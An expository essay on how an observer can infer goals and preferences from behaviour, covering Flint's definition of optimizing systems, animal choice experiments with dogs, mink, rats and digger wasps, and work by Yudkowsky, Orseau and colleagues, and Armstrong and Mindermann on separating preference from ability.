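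Leaving chance aside, the definition can be put in symbols. Let $B$ be the basin, $T$ the target set, and $\varphi_t(x)$ the configuration that the system reaches after time $t$ if it starts at $x$ and nothing disturbs it. Then

$$|T| \ll |B| \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_t(x) \in T \ \text{ for every } x \in B \text{ and all large enough } t$$

Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, $x = 1$, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x^2 = 2$. The first adjustment raises the guess to 1.004, and the guess eventually settles at about 1.41421. If someone pauses the program halfway and changes the guess to 5, the program still reaches the same answer. In most programs, by contrast, overwriting a variable during a run has no effect, produces a wrong answer or causes a crash.

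With the step size in the code, the program recovers from any number between 0 and about 15.9, but Flint's claim that it recovers from whatever number someone puts in is too strong. If someone puts in −1, it settles at −1.41421, which also makes $(x^2-2)^2$ zero. Above about 22.4, each adjustment overshoots by more than the last and the guess never settles. The example still works, and it illustrates Flint's more general point that every basin has an edge.

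A reviewer of the essay objected that the clause about disturbances is redundant, and that what remains is an *attractor*, a standard concept in the mathematics of changing systems. The formula supports this objection for a single disturbance, which moves the system to a new configuration $x'$. If $x'$ is still in the basin, the system will reach the target from there, so persistence is just plasticity from a new starting point. But repeated disturbances can keep a system from ever reaching the target, even if none of them pushes it out of the basin.

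Flint's definition applies to a whole system, such as a team of builders together with their materials, tools and food. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back, and the system still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. Flint compares such systems along three dimensions:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but probably not if someone alters critical code in its computer.
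- **Duality** is how far an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it acts on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase. It is impossible for a tree, because the tree is both the thing that grows and the thing that does the growing.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells could send the robot to a new destination, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is in between, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells.

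Flint then applies the definition to some simple systems.

| System | Disturbance | What happens next | Flint's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Someone moves the ball up the slope | It rolls back to the bottom | Optimizing, but weakly |
| Moving billiard balls | Someone shifts one ball a few inches | They come to rest in a very different arrangement | Not optimizing |
| Satellite in orbit | Its speed changes slightly | It follows a new orbit | Not optimizing |
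| Growing tree | Someone cuts off a branch | It grows to full size in a different shape | Optimizing |
| Sleeping dog | Someone moves it a few inches | It wakes up and finds its water bowl | Optimizing |

The verdict on the satellite seems right, although elsewhere in the essay Flint gives a satellite as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop that a system settles into. An orbit is a loop, but a satellite that leaves it does not tend to return.

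The billiard balls are a less clear case. They have no tendency to reach any particular arrangement, but friction eventually stops them wherever anyone moves them. If the target is "all the balls at rest", the table reaches it from almost any starting point. This target is also very small, because rest is only one of the countless velocities a ball can have. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes a billiard table an optimizing system with respect to rest. Flint reached the opposite conclusion by considering only targets that specify where the balls stop.

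The tree is the most relevant case for natural selection. Flint argues that natural selection may explain how a tree that grows back after losing a branch came to exist, but it doesn't drive that particular tree towards its full size. A growing tree and an evolving population are separate systems with different targets, so testing one doesn't test the other.

The capped bottle of water is not an optimizing system under this definition, because its basin is no larger than the target. If someone takes a drop out of the bottle, the drop has no tendency to go back.

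### Weak optimizers and inflated basins

A definition that counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system may seem too broad. To exclude such cases, Nagel required the success to come from an independent mechanism, like the governor that regulates an engine's speed. McShea found no principled way to distinguish the governor from the ball, since both obey the laws of nature.

McShea and Flint both prefer to accept the ball as a very weak case. Flint compares a ball rolling into a valley by itself with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If someone puts up a barrier halfway down, the first ball stops there, but a capable robot lifts the second one over. The robot also adds weaknesses, because changing a single bit in its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the top instead. Flint sees a continuous range of systems between these two, robust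 to more and more kinds of disturbance.

This answer works as long as premise 4 of the inference is kept. The ball does return to the bottom, so it satisfies premise 3 within a narrow range. But an observer can already predict where the ball will go from the shape of the valley, and adding a preference doesn't improve the prediction. Friction likewise makes a preference unnecessary for predicting the billiard balls. A thermostat is harder because the answer depends on what the observer knows. An engineer with the circuit diagram doesn't need to mention a target, but someone who knows only that the dial is set to 20°C will predict the room's temperature best by treating 20°C as the target.

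The size of the basin can also be manipulated. A commenter on Flint's essay imagined adding any number of dummy variables to the description of a system, and a rule that sets them all to zero at every step. Forty yes-or-no dummies would make the basin about 1.1 trillion times larger and leave the target the same size. The system would look like a far more powerful optimizer and seem robust along forty new dimensions.

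Only variables that a system resets cause this problem. Variables that it ignores can end up with any value, so they enlarge the target as much as the basin. Flint's insistence on describing real physical systems is a good reply to imaginary resets, but some resets are real. A program that clears a million bits of memory brings them all to zero from any starting point. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of the system's possible configurations, but conceded that the result would probably still depend on the observer's assumptions. Premise 4 helps more here too, because "this program sets its memory to zero" already predicts everything the program will do.

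The target must also be small compared with the basin, as premise 1 requires. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* proposed that nature maximizes entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, and that this is why gas spreads out to fill a vacuum. Another replied that this amounts to being 99.9999% sure that the outcome will belong to a class containing 99.9999% of all outcomes. Flint similarly considers the whole universe at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because almost all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy.

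### Who chooses the interventions

The result also depends on which disturbances the observer chooses, because almost anything will pass if they are gentle enough and everything will fail if they are violent enough. Moving a chair in the next room does not test whether a dog can still find its water bowl, because the chair would not have stopped it. Tugby's account of persistence excludes such trials by counting something as a disturbance only if it would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated.

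Applying this rule requires some idea of what would have happened without compensation, and the rival explanation is usually the best source. If the rival explanation is that a driver is following a list of turns, closing a street tests it only if that street is on the list. Tossing a double-headed coin higher or from a different hand is no use, because it will land heads anyway. An intervention is most informative when the rival explanation predicts failure and the attribution of a target predicts success. Choosing the interventions before seeing any results also helps, since an observer who chooses afterwards can keep the successes and dismiss each failure as an unfair test.

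These precautions don't make the result independent of the observer, but they make it much harder to rig. Once an observer has stated a target and a list of disturbances, other people can check whether the system still reaches the target. The conclusion should be no broader than the list. Someone who has moved a sleeping dog a few inches has good reason to expect it to find its bowl from across the room, but much less reason to expect it to do so from across town.

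The reviewer of Flint's essay wanted a more demanding standard for agents. On this view, an agent must be able to steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing which one it is in, which requires learning as well as optimization. A ball rolls to the bottom of its valley without learning anything about the valley. The airport driver would meet the higher standard by reaching airports in cities where they had never driven.

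## Testing what an animal prefers

Researchers often run the kind of test that *Optimization Process Notes* suggests for an imaginary dog. They put two things in front of an animal, let it take one, and repeat the choice many times.

Lazaro, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of Edible and Leisure Reinforcers with Domestic Dogs*, tested the preferences of ten pet dogs among six foods, including cheese, carrot and hot dog. An experimenter put two pieces of food half a metre apart and released the dog from a metre away. As soon as the dog ate one piece, the experimenter removed the other. Six foods make 15 pairs, so 15 trials covered every pair once. The food that a dog took most often counted as its favourite.

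Testing every pair also helps show whether a dog has a consistent preference ordering. If a dog takes cheese over hot dog, hot dog over carrot, and carrot over cheese, its choices form a cycle, like Yudkowsky's three alleles. One cycle proves little, though, because a dog choosing at random from each pair of three foods will produce one a quarter of the time.

Some dogs care more about where the food is than what it is. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* (Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere, 2024) describes a dog called Toby who went to the right-hand feeder in all ten trials. His owner had put each of the two feeders on the right five times, so Toby chose each one five times and the researchers recorded no preference. If the feeders had never changed places, he would have chosen the same one all ten times. Researchers call this tendency to favor one side a *position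 bias* or *side bias*, and swapping the sides is the standard precaution against it. Lazaro and colleagues also excluded any dog whose side bias they could not correct.

### Seven out of ten

An observer also has to decide how lopsided the choices must be to count as a preference. In *The behaviour of overweight dogs shows similarity with personality traits*, Pogány, Torda and colleagues (2018) offered each dog a plate with a dog treat on one side and a piece of carrot or orange on the other. Each dog chose ten times, and the experimenter turned the plate round at random between choices. If the dog ate one food seven or more times, the researchers called that food "preferred".

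A dog choosing at random would meet this rule fairly often. Ten choices between two foods can go $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways, and the chance that a particular food wins at least seven is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{120+45+10+1}{1024} = \frac{176}{1024} \approx 17\%$$

A dog with no preference between two foods has a 17% chance of picking a food named in advance at least seven times out of ten. The chance that it picks one food or the other that often is twice as high, 34%, so about a third of dogs with no preference would appear to have one. On Yudkowsky's measure, seven out of ten for a food named in advance equals only about 2.5 bits.

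A stricter rule reduces this risk but misses more of the dogs that do have a preference. The last column of the table is for a dog that takes its favourite food 90% of the time.

| Choices needed out of ten | Random dog, food named in advance | Random dog, either food | Dog with a 90% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17.2% | 34.4% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 10.9% | 93.0% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 73.6% |
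| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 34.9% |

Turning the plate at random doesn't fully solve position bias. Suppose a dog always eats from the left. If each food has an even chance of being on the left in each trial, the treat will be there at least seven times out of ten in 17% of tests, so this dog will pass as often as one choosing at random. If each food is on the left exactly five times, the dog will always choose the treat five times out of ten, so it will fail.

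The rule was good enough for Pogány and colleagues, who only wanted to check, before their main experiments, that dogs preferred the treat to carrot or orange. Few people would doubt that. A dog that chooses the treat 90% of the time is almost six times as likely to pass as a dog choosing at random, so a pass is useful support for something already probable but would be poor evidence for a surprising claim.

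More trials make a weak preference easier to distinguish from chance. In *Incentive motivation in pet dogs*, Bremhorst, Bütler and colleagues (2018) gave 16 dogs up to 60 choices each between a constant reward, which was always the dog's favourite food, and a varied one, which could be any of three foods. One dog chose the varied reward 39 times out of 60. This is only 65%, but a dog choosing at random would have less than a 3% chance of favouring either reward that heavily.

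An animal's preference may change during a long test. In the first 30 choices only two dogs showed a significant preference for variety, but in the last 30 five did. Bremhorst and colleagues suggest that the dogs gradually got used to their favourite food. Over the whole session six dogs preferred the constant reward, six preferred variety and four showed no clear preference. The average across all the dogs was close to chance, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that dogs have no preference.

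Each dog's two options stayed on the same sides throughout, so a side bias could have produced some of these results. The researchers thought this unlikely because side biases tend to strengthen over time, whereas even the dogs that preferred the constant reward chose it less often as the session went on.

### Food or petting

Preferences are harder to infer when the options are different kinds of thing. In *Most domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) prefer food to petting* (2014), the dog behaviour researchers Erica Feuerbacher and Clive Wynne had dogs choose between a person who gave food and a person who gave petting. According to Scientific American's *The data is in*, which described the work before its publication, each dog had a minute to learn which person gave what, then five minutes to move freely between them.

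The dogs went through five such sessions. Food came continuously in some, at 15-second intervals in one, and not at all in another. All the pet dogs and many of the shelter dogs began by preferring the person with food. When food became scarcer, the shelter dogs readily moved to the person who petted them. Most of the pet dogs didn't, and often ignored that person even when there was no food. In the session with 15-second intervals, a stray called Raleigh waited about eight seconds for food, then gave up and spent the rest of the session being stroked. When the food came back, almost all the dogs returned to it.

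Feuerbacher and Wynne also varied the place and the person doing the petting. Pet dogs behaved more like shelter dogs when their own owner petted them in an unfamiliar room. In a later experiment, which Feuerbacher describes in *is your dog social butterfly* (2018), the owner and a stranger both offered petting for ten minutes. Scientific American's *Do Dogs Always Prefer Their Owners?* reports that the dogs spent almost 80% of their interaction time with their owner in an unfamiliar laboratory room, but in familiar surroundings they spent only about 30% with their owner and the rest with the stranger.

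Dogs could have a stable preference despite these reversals, like the prisoner who always wants whichever of food, water and a book is missing. Pet dogs get plenty of petting and shelter dogs get little. An owner may also matter more to a dog in a strange room than at home. Like any attributed preference, this explanation has to predict something in advance.

One prediction is that dogs will choose their owners more often after a long separation. The pet dogs in the 2014 experiment had gone at least an hour without food but no more than ten minutes without their owner, which may have made them more likely to choose food. In *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation to their owner/caregiver*, Isernia, Wynne and colleagues (2022) therefore kept ten pet dogs from both food and their owners for at least four hours. They did the same with six hand-reared wolves, which were separated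 from a familiar caregiver instead of an owner.

At the start of each trial, the person stood in one marked circle and the food lay in another, two metres away. Nobody handed out the food. The person petted and praised the animal only while it had at least two paws in or on the edge of their circle. Each trial lasted a minute, and the person stood on the left in half the trials. The researchers analysed up to four trials per animal.

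The dogs went to their owner first in 70% of trials, which was not significantly different from chance. The wolves went to the food first in 75% of trials, which was significantly different from chance. The median dog spent 66% of its interaction time with its owner, while the median wolf spent 22% with the caregiver.

The long separation seems to have made little difference. In the most similar condition of the 2014 experiment, dogs went to their owner first slightly less than 60% of the time. They spent 44% of their interaction time in the first minute with the owner, compared with an average of about half in the new experiment. So the prediction received weak support at best. Isernia and colleagues suggest that a few minutes apart may make a dog want its owner as much as four hours do, but this new hypothesis needs its own test.

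The length of the test mattered more. In the 2014 study, the same dogs spent less than 10% of the full five-minute session with their owners. If Feuerbacher and Wynne had stopped after one minute, they would have reported that dogs were nearly indifferent between food and their owners.

The 70% figure is weaker evidence that dogs prefer their owners than 40 independent choices would be, because it comes from ten dogs choosing four times each. Some dogs spent all their time with the owner and others all of it with the food, so a dog's second choice often repeated its first. Treating such repeated choices as independent is a common mistake. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time, but when the researchers treated each dog as a single observation, they calculated a probability of about 9%.

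The comparison with wolves is less secure. The test food was summer sausage, an occasional treat, for the wolves and an ordinary meal for the dogs. Keepers fed the wolves three times a week, while owners fed the dogs twice a day. The wolves were mostly older, and when the statistical model included age, the difference in first choices between dogs and wolves was no longer clear. In the third trial, the day after the wolves' main meal, most of them went to their caregiver first, so hunger may explain at least part of their apparent preference for food.

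Experiments on free-ranging dogs in India suggest the same thing. In *Food, Affection and Gaze*, Nandi, Aditya and colleagues (2025) tested 150 dogs and found that they prioritized energy-rich food over contact with strangers. In *Treats or Affection?*, Nandi, Lahiri and colleagues (2025) had two strangers visit each dog. One gave it raw chicken and the other petted it, and two minutes later both called it at once. On the first day, 30 of 45 dogs went to the person who had given chicken, but from the second day on, their choices were no different from chance.

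The researchers concluded that food and petting contribute equally to a dog's bond with a person over time. But the dogs may have learned that neither person gave them anything during the choice itself, so it no longer mattered whom they approached. *The Effect of Domestication and Experience on the Social Interaction of Dogs* reports a similar test in which 14 pet dogs at a day-care centre chose the person who had earlier given food and 15 chose the one who had given social contact. In both tests, the observer infers which reward a dog wants from the person it picks, but a dog that wants food can pick the wrong person because it has forgotten who had the food.

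We can fairly conclude that most dogs prefer food to petting when the food keeps coming and they have had plenty of company. This is narrower than "dogs prefer food" but more useful, because it predicts when a dog will switch between the two. To write down a dog's preference ordering, an observer has to rank combinations of object and situation, such as food when hungry or the owner in a strange place, instead of single objects.

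### Working for food

Rothkoff and colleagues asked instead whether dogs would rather work for their food than get it without effort. Rats, starlings and hens sometimes work for food even when identical food is freely available beside them, a behavior biologists call *contrafreeloading*. One explanation is that searching teaches an animal where food might be in future.

Thirty-eight pet dogs took part at home. Owners put half of each meal on an open tray and hid the other half in a snuffle mat, a piece of matting with strips of fabric that the dog has to nose through. They placed the tray and mat two feet apart and released the dog from six feet away. The researchers counted a dog as preferring the tray or the mat if it went to that one first in at least eight of ten meals.

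By this rule, 22 dogs preferred free food, 15 had no preference, and one, called Karma, preferred to work. If all 38 dogs had chosen at random, about two would have met the rule for each feeder. Karma's eight out of ten could therefore easily be luck, but luck could not explain 22 dogs preferring the tray.

Rothkoff and colleagues also concluded that most of the dogs were *willing* to work, since 30 of them went to the mat first at least once. But a dog that went to the mat first only by accident, one time in ten, would still meet that standard 65% of the time. Their other measure is more convincing. Every dog at some point left food on the tray, spent at least two seconds at the mat, and then came back to the tray. A dog that wanted only to eat as much as possible for the least effort would have had no reason to do this.

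### How hard an animal will push

A choice between two options shows which one an animal prefers, but not how strongly. A person who always picks tea over coffee may care so little that they would switch if the tea cost a penny more. The thesis *Comparing demand and preference assessments for food products in dogs* warns that free choice can be a poor measure of a reward's value for this reason, and compares free-choice tests with tests of demand.

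The usual remedy is to require more work for each successive reward. In the second part of their study, Lazaro and colleagues taught each dog to touch the experimenter's fist with its muzzle. The first reward took one touch, the second two, the third three and so on, so a dog had to make 55 touches to earn ten rewards. Nine of the ten dogs worked more for their favourite food than for their favourite toy, and for seven the difference was significant. When every touch had earned a reward, two of the dogs had completed all their trials for both food and toys, so the easier task could not show which they preferred. Feuerbacher and Wynne (2012), in *Relative Efficacy of Human Social Interaction and Food as Reinforcers*, had earlier used nose touches to compare food with brief human contact in dogs and wolves.

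Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough used weighted doors to test what farmed mink prefer in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001). Mink in the wild hunt in and around water, but mink on fur farms live in small cages and many never swim. The researchers gave farmed mink access to several compartments, including one with a pool of water, one with a second nest, one with toys and an empty one. They then added weights to the doors and recorded how heavy a door each mink would still open to get in.

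The mink pushed hardest for the pool. The empty compartment was a control, because an animal might push through a door just to have more space or something to do. The weighted doors also help separate preference from ability. A mink that can push open a heavy door to the pool is strong enough to open an equally heavy one to the toys, so if it doesn't, weakness is unlikely to be the reason.

When the researchers locked the mink out of the pool for a day, the animals' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose much as they did when the mink had no food. This second kind of evidence that the pool mattered to them doesn't depend on how they behave at doors. Neither result shows what swimming is like for a mink, or whether the mink wanted the water itself or something that usually comes with it.

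### Goals and habits

A rat that has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets will keep pressing it day after day. It might press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing, regardless of what follows. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*. Watching the rat press for more days under the same conditions can't show which kind it is, because both would produce the same pressing.

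Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to do so in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). It had three stages:

1. Rats learned to press a lever for one type of food pellet. They also received a second type, which arrived whether they pressed or not.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters made some rats ill after eating the first type of pellet and other rats ill after eating the second, by injecting them with lithium chloride. The rats came to avoid whichever pellet had preceded the illness.
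3. The lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The third stage has to be run without food because otherwise a rat could press, receive a pellet, find it disgusting and learn from that to stop. With no pellets arriving, a rat could only press less by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever produces these pellets and that these pellets are now bad.

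Adams followed this up in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982). Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the illness pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before. Long practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

This result complicates inferring goals from a record of success, because the rats with the longest record were the ones whose pressing depended least on wanting the pellets. Their behaviour still hit its target every day while the pellets were good to eat, so an observer could have predicted it by treating pellets as the target. The prediction would have failed only when the value of the pellets changed. A habit can therefore satisfy step 5 of the inference within the conditions that formed it. To call the rat an agent, meaning something that chooses actions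 for the results it expects, an observer needs a test like the one Adams and Dickinson devised.

### The digger wasp

Writers on minds and machines have often used the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of an animal that only seems to have a goal. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. She then comes out, pulls the cricket in, lays an egg on it and seals the burrow, so that her larva will have fresh food. But if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The story goes that she will repeat this for ever if they keep moving the cricket.

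The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the observation in 1879 and reported moving one wasp's cricket about forty times. Dean Wooldridge retold it in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine.

The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in *The Sphex story* (2013) and found that the evidence had always been mixed, from Fabre's first report to the last experimental study in 1985. When Fabre tried the same trick on another colony, the wasps took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in after two or three repetitions. The popular versions leave this out. Keijzer criticized writers for repeating the anecdote as proof that insects are rigid when the published observations did not support so simple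 a conclusion.

Even the wasp that never gave up compensated for the disturbance, by fetching the cricket back every time. She failed to get it underground because Fabre moved it again whenever she was about to succeed. Checking the burrow again wasn't obviously foolish, since something had evidently been near the entrance while she was away. But her behaviour suggests that she had no way of noticing that the same thing had just happened thirty-nine times.

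Another of Fabre's experiments is harder to explain away. He interrupted a related wasp as she was sealing her burrow, opened it, and took out the prey and the egg. The wasp went in, came out, and carefully finished sealing the empty burrow. Like the rats that had earned 500 pellets, she kept doing something that no longer achieved anything of value.

If each step simply triggers the next, then when Fabre interferes with the wasp, a list of the steps will predict her behavior better than any description of her goal. When nobody interferes, it is easier to predict that the prey will end up in a sealed burrow with an egg on it. This prediction holds for wasps that dig in different soils and drag crickets from different directions.

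## Telling preference from ability

In a choice experiment, both foods are within easy reach, so a dog that leaves one could have taken it. In other settings, it is often unclear whether the animal could have taken what it left. A dog that leaves a bone on a high shelf may not want it, or may want it but be unable to get it. Watching the dog leave the bone there for another month won't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same behavior.

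The owner can tell preference from ability by moving the bone to the floor, which removes the difficulty, or by keeping the difficulty and replacing the bone with cheese, which this dog always eats.

| Bone on the floor | Cheese on the shelf | Likeliest reason for leaving the bone on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it | Leaves it | It wants the bone but can't reach the shelf |
| Leaves it | Fetches it | It can reach the shelf but doesn't want the bone |
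| Leaves it | Leaves it | It doesn't want the bone, and probably couldn't reach it anyway |
| Takes it | Fetches it | It doesn't want the bone enough to climb for it, or didn't know it was there |

The last row shows that ignorance, as well as preference or ability, could explain what the dog does. If the dog watches its owner put the bone on the shelf, ignorance is unlikely. Raising the shelf a little at a time would measure how much effort the dog will make to get the bone, as the weighted doors did for the mink.

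Both tests assume that a dog takes what it wants when nothing prevents it. This assumption is very hard to justify from behaviour alone, even though it seems obvious.

### What an attribution costs

Robin Hanson's worry that any behaviour optimizes some preference ordering also applies to the shelf. The dog might prefer that the bones stay there, in which case it has succeeded every day. An observer can always construct such an ordering by putting whatever happened at the top.

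Yudkowsky replies that describing a target has to shorten the account of what happens. *Measuring Optimization Power* restates this in terms of evidence. An observer uses some of the evidence to infer whether there is an optimizer, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. The resulting gain in accuracy on the rest has to outweigh the evidence used.

Suppose a dog chooses 20 times from eight foods and takes the bone 18 times. An observer who doesn't mention a target needs 3 bits to report each choice, or 60 bits in total. Suppose also that it takes 5 bits to claim that the dog has a target, 3 bits to say which food it is, and 4 bits to give the dog's reliability as one of 16 levels, here 90%. Each bone then takes only 0.15 bits to report and each exception takes 6.1 bits, so the 20 choices take 15 bits, and the total is 27 bits instead of 60. On average, it takes six choices for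 the shorter reports to save more than the 12 bits used for the three claims.

Describing a preference ordering that puts this exact sequence of 20 choices at the top takes as long as listing the choices, as with the random-looking string of coin flips. The ordering also doesn't predict the twenty-first choice.

Yudkowsky also told Hanson that most things worth describing as optimizers have preferences that last longer than people observe them. He thought expecting this stability was enough to get started, even with aliens or evolution. Things of the same kind also often have similar preferences, so someone who has studied one dog needs less information to describe the next.

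Comparing explanations by length also counts against inventing a preference to excuse each failure. If a dog eats bones, cheese and sausage from the floor but leaves all three on the shelf, "it can't climb" explains every failure, while a dislike of high bones, high cheese and high sausage takes three separate claims. However, "it dislikes heights" is about as short as "it can't climb". To choose between these two, the owner could carry the dog up to a platform with an easy ramp and see whether it hurries down.

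### Agents and devices

Daniel Dennett calls it the *intentional stance* when someone predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone who takes the *physical stance* instead predicts it from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by what it is trying to maximize. The observer starts with even odds and then applies Bayes' rule:

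$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and $M_d$ is its probability averaged over all the rules.

A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The Go-playing network AlphaGo is also a device in one sense, because it can choose good moves without searching ahead, but its rule is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

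Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it. If it was an agent, it wanted to reach one of the balloons but had some chance of making a wrong move at each step. Their results correspond to the following odds.

| What the triangle did | Odds |
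|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent, if agents can change goals |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

A system can therefore be rather bad at reaching its target and still give strong evidence that it has one. The inefficient route gave stronger evidence than the direct one because its balloon was hard to reach, which outweighed the wasted steps.

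The results also depend heavily on which descriptions the observer allows. If agents can't change goals, the odds for the third path become about a trillion to one in favor of a device. The random path is classed as a device only because the method has just two options. Assuming that all four moves were equally likely would have made those 100 steps about 20 times as probable as the device descriptions did.

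In another trial, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classified it as a device. Orseau and colleagues note that someone might say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that this seems unnecessary once they know the simple rule. The comparison wasn't quite fair to that description, because it included only balloons as possible goals.

The method represents preference as a goal and ability as a separate error rate. The error rate can range from 0 to 100%, and at 100% the triangle wants a balloon but never makes a right move. A triangle that always moved away from the red balloon would therefore fit well as one that wanted the red balloon and had a 100% error rate, although most people would say it wanted to avoid the balloon.

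### Wanting the opposite and always failing

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations can remove this ambiguity.

1. Suppose an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. This complete description of behaviour is the person's *policy*, $\pi$.
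2. To find out what the person wants, the observer must split the policy into two parts. A *reward function* $R$ gives the value that the person places on each action in each situation. A *planner* $p$ turns these values into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$.
3. Every reward function fits if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and follows $\pi$ regardless.
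4. The observer therefore needs some other reason to choose a pair, and the obvious one is simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
5. For any planner $p$, there is an opposite planner $-p$ that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. It follows that $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

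Garry Kasparov's games would look the same whether he wanted to win and was superb at chess, or wanted to lose and was so bad at losing that he nearly always found a winning move. Moving the dog's bone to the floor doesn't separate preference from ability either, because a dog that takes it might hate bones and be hopeless at avoiding them.

The simplest pairs of preference and ability are even stranger. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. In another, the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, which is Hanson's objection again. In a third, the person always wants to do anything else and always fails. Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The descriptions of these three pairs are only slightly longer than the policy's.

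A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and they label it a conjecture. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it does require a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that expressed the realistic account in a single symbol.

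Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. If such a system assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits everything it has seen would make its choices at least half as bad as the worst possible.

The argument doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson. Describing Kasparov as wanting to win still shortens an account of his games, but so does the reversed description, so we can't choose between them by how well they predict. Step 5 of the inference from repeated success avoids this problem by defining "preferring" narrowly. If Kasparov's ordering put defeats at the top, he would keep reaching the bottom of it, and his optimization power would be close to zero.

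This definition works less well when a system often fails. Someone who tries to give up smoking but keeps smoking would count as preferring to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar criticism of economists who infer preferences from choices by assuming that people are rational, because people can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail. Yet people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

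### Whether a preference is a fact

A reader called Veedrac objected that the argument is about formulas, whereas people are physical objects. Even if simplicity doesn't distinguish $(p, R)$ from $(-p, -R)$, it might distinguish a person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably fails. The second person's brain might need extra parts, for instance, which would make its physical description longer.

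Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that attributing preferences to someone is a stance an observer takes towards them for some purpose, not a fact about the world. People take much the same stance towards each other because they have evolved similar capacities for empathy, and this agreement makes preferences seem like facts. Empathy also makes other people easy to predict, but only for an observer who already has it. Armstrong compares this to explaining lightning by saying that Thor is angry, which sounds simple to a human but is much more complicated than electromagnetism.

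In the discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter compared preferences to temperatures. A scale could give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and simplicity doesn't favour either, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. On this view, the minus sign comes from the choice of scale rather than from the person. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in people, and that it is enough for people to have preferences in a subjective sense.

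Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, so anyone can tell which of two objects is hotter without choosing a scale. The comparison with temperature suggests that Veedrac's side needs a similar physical sign for the direction of a preference, one that doesn't depend on first assuming how competent the person is.

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that suggests how to tell preference from ability. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think she is ahead because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he is ahead because of his manner. Calling is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

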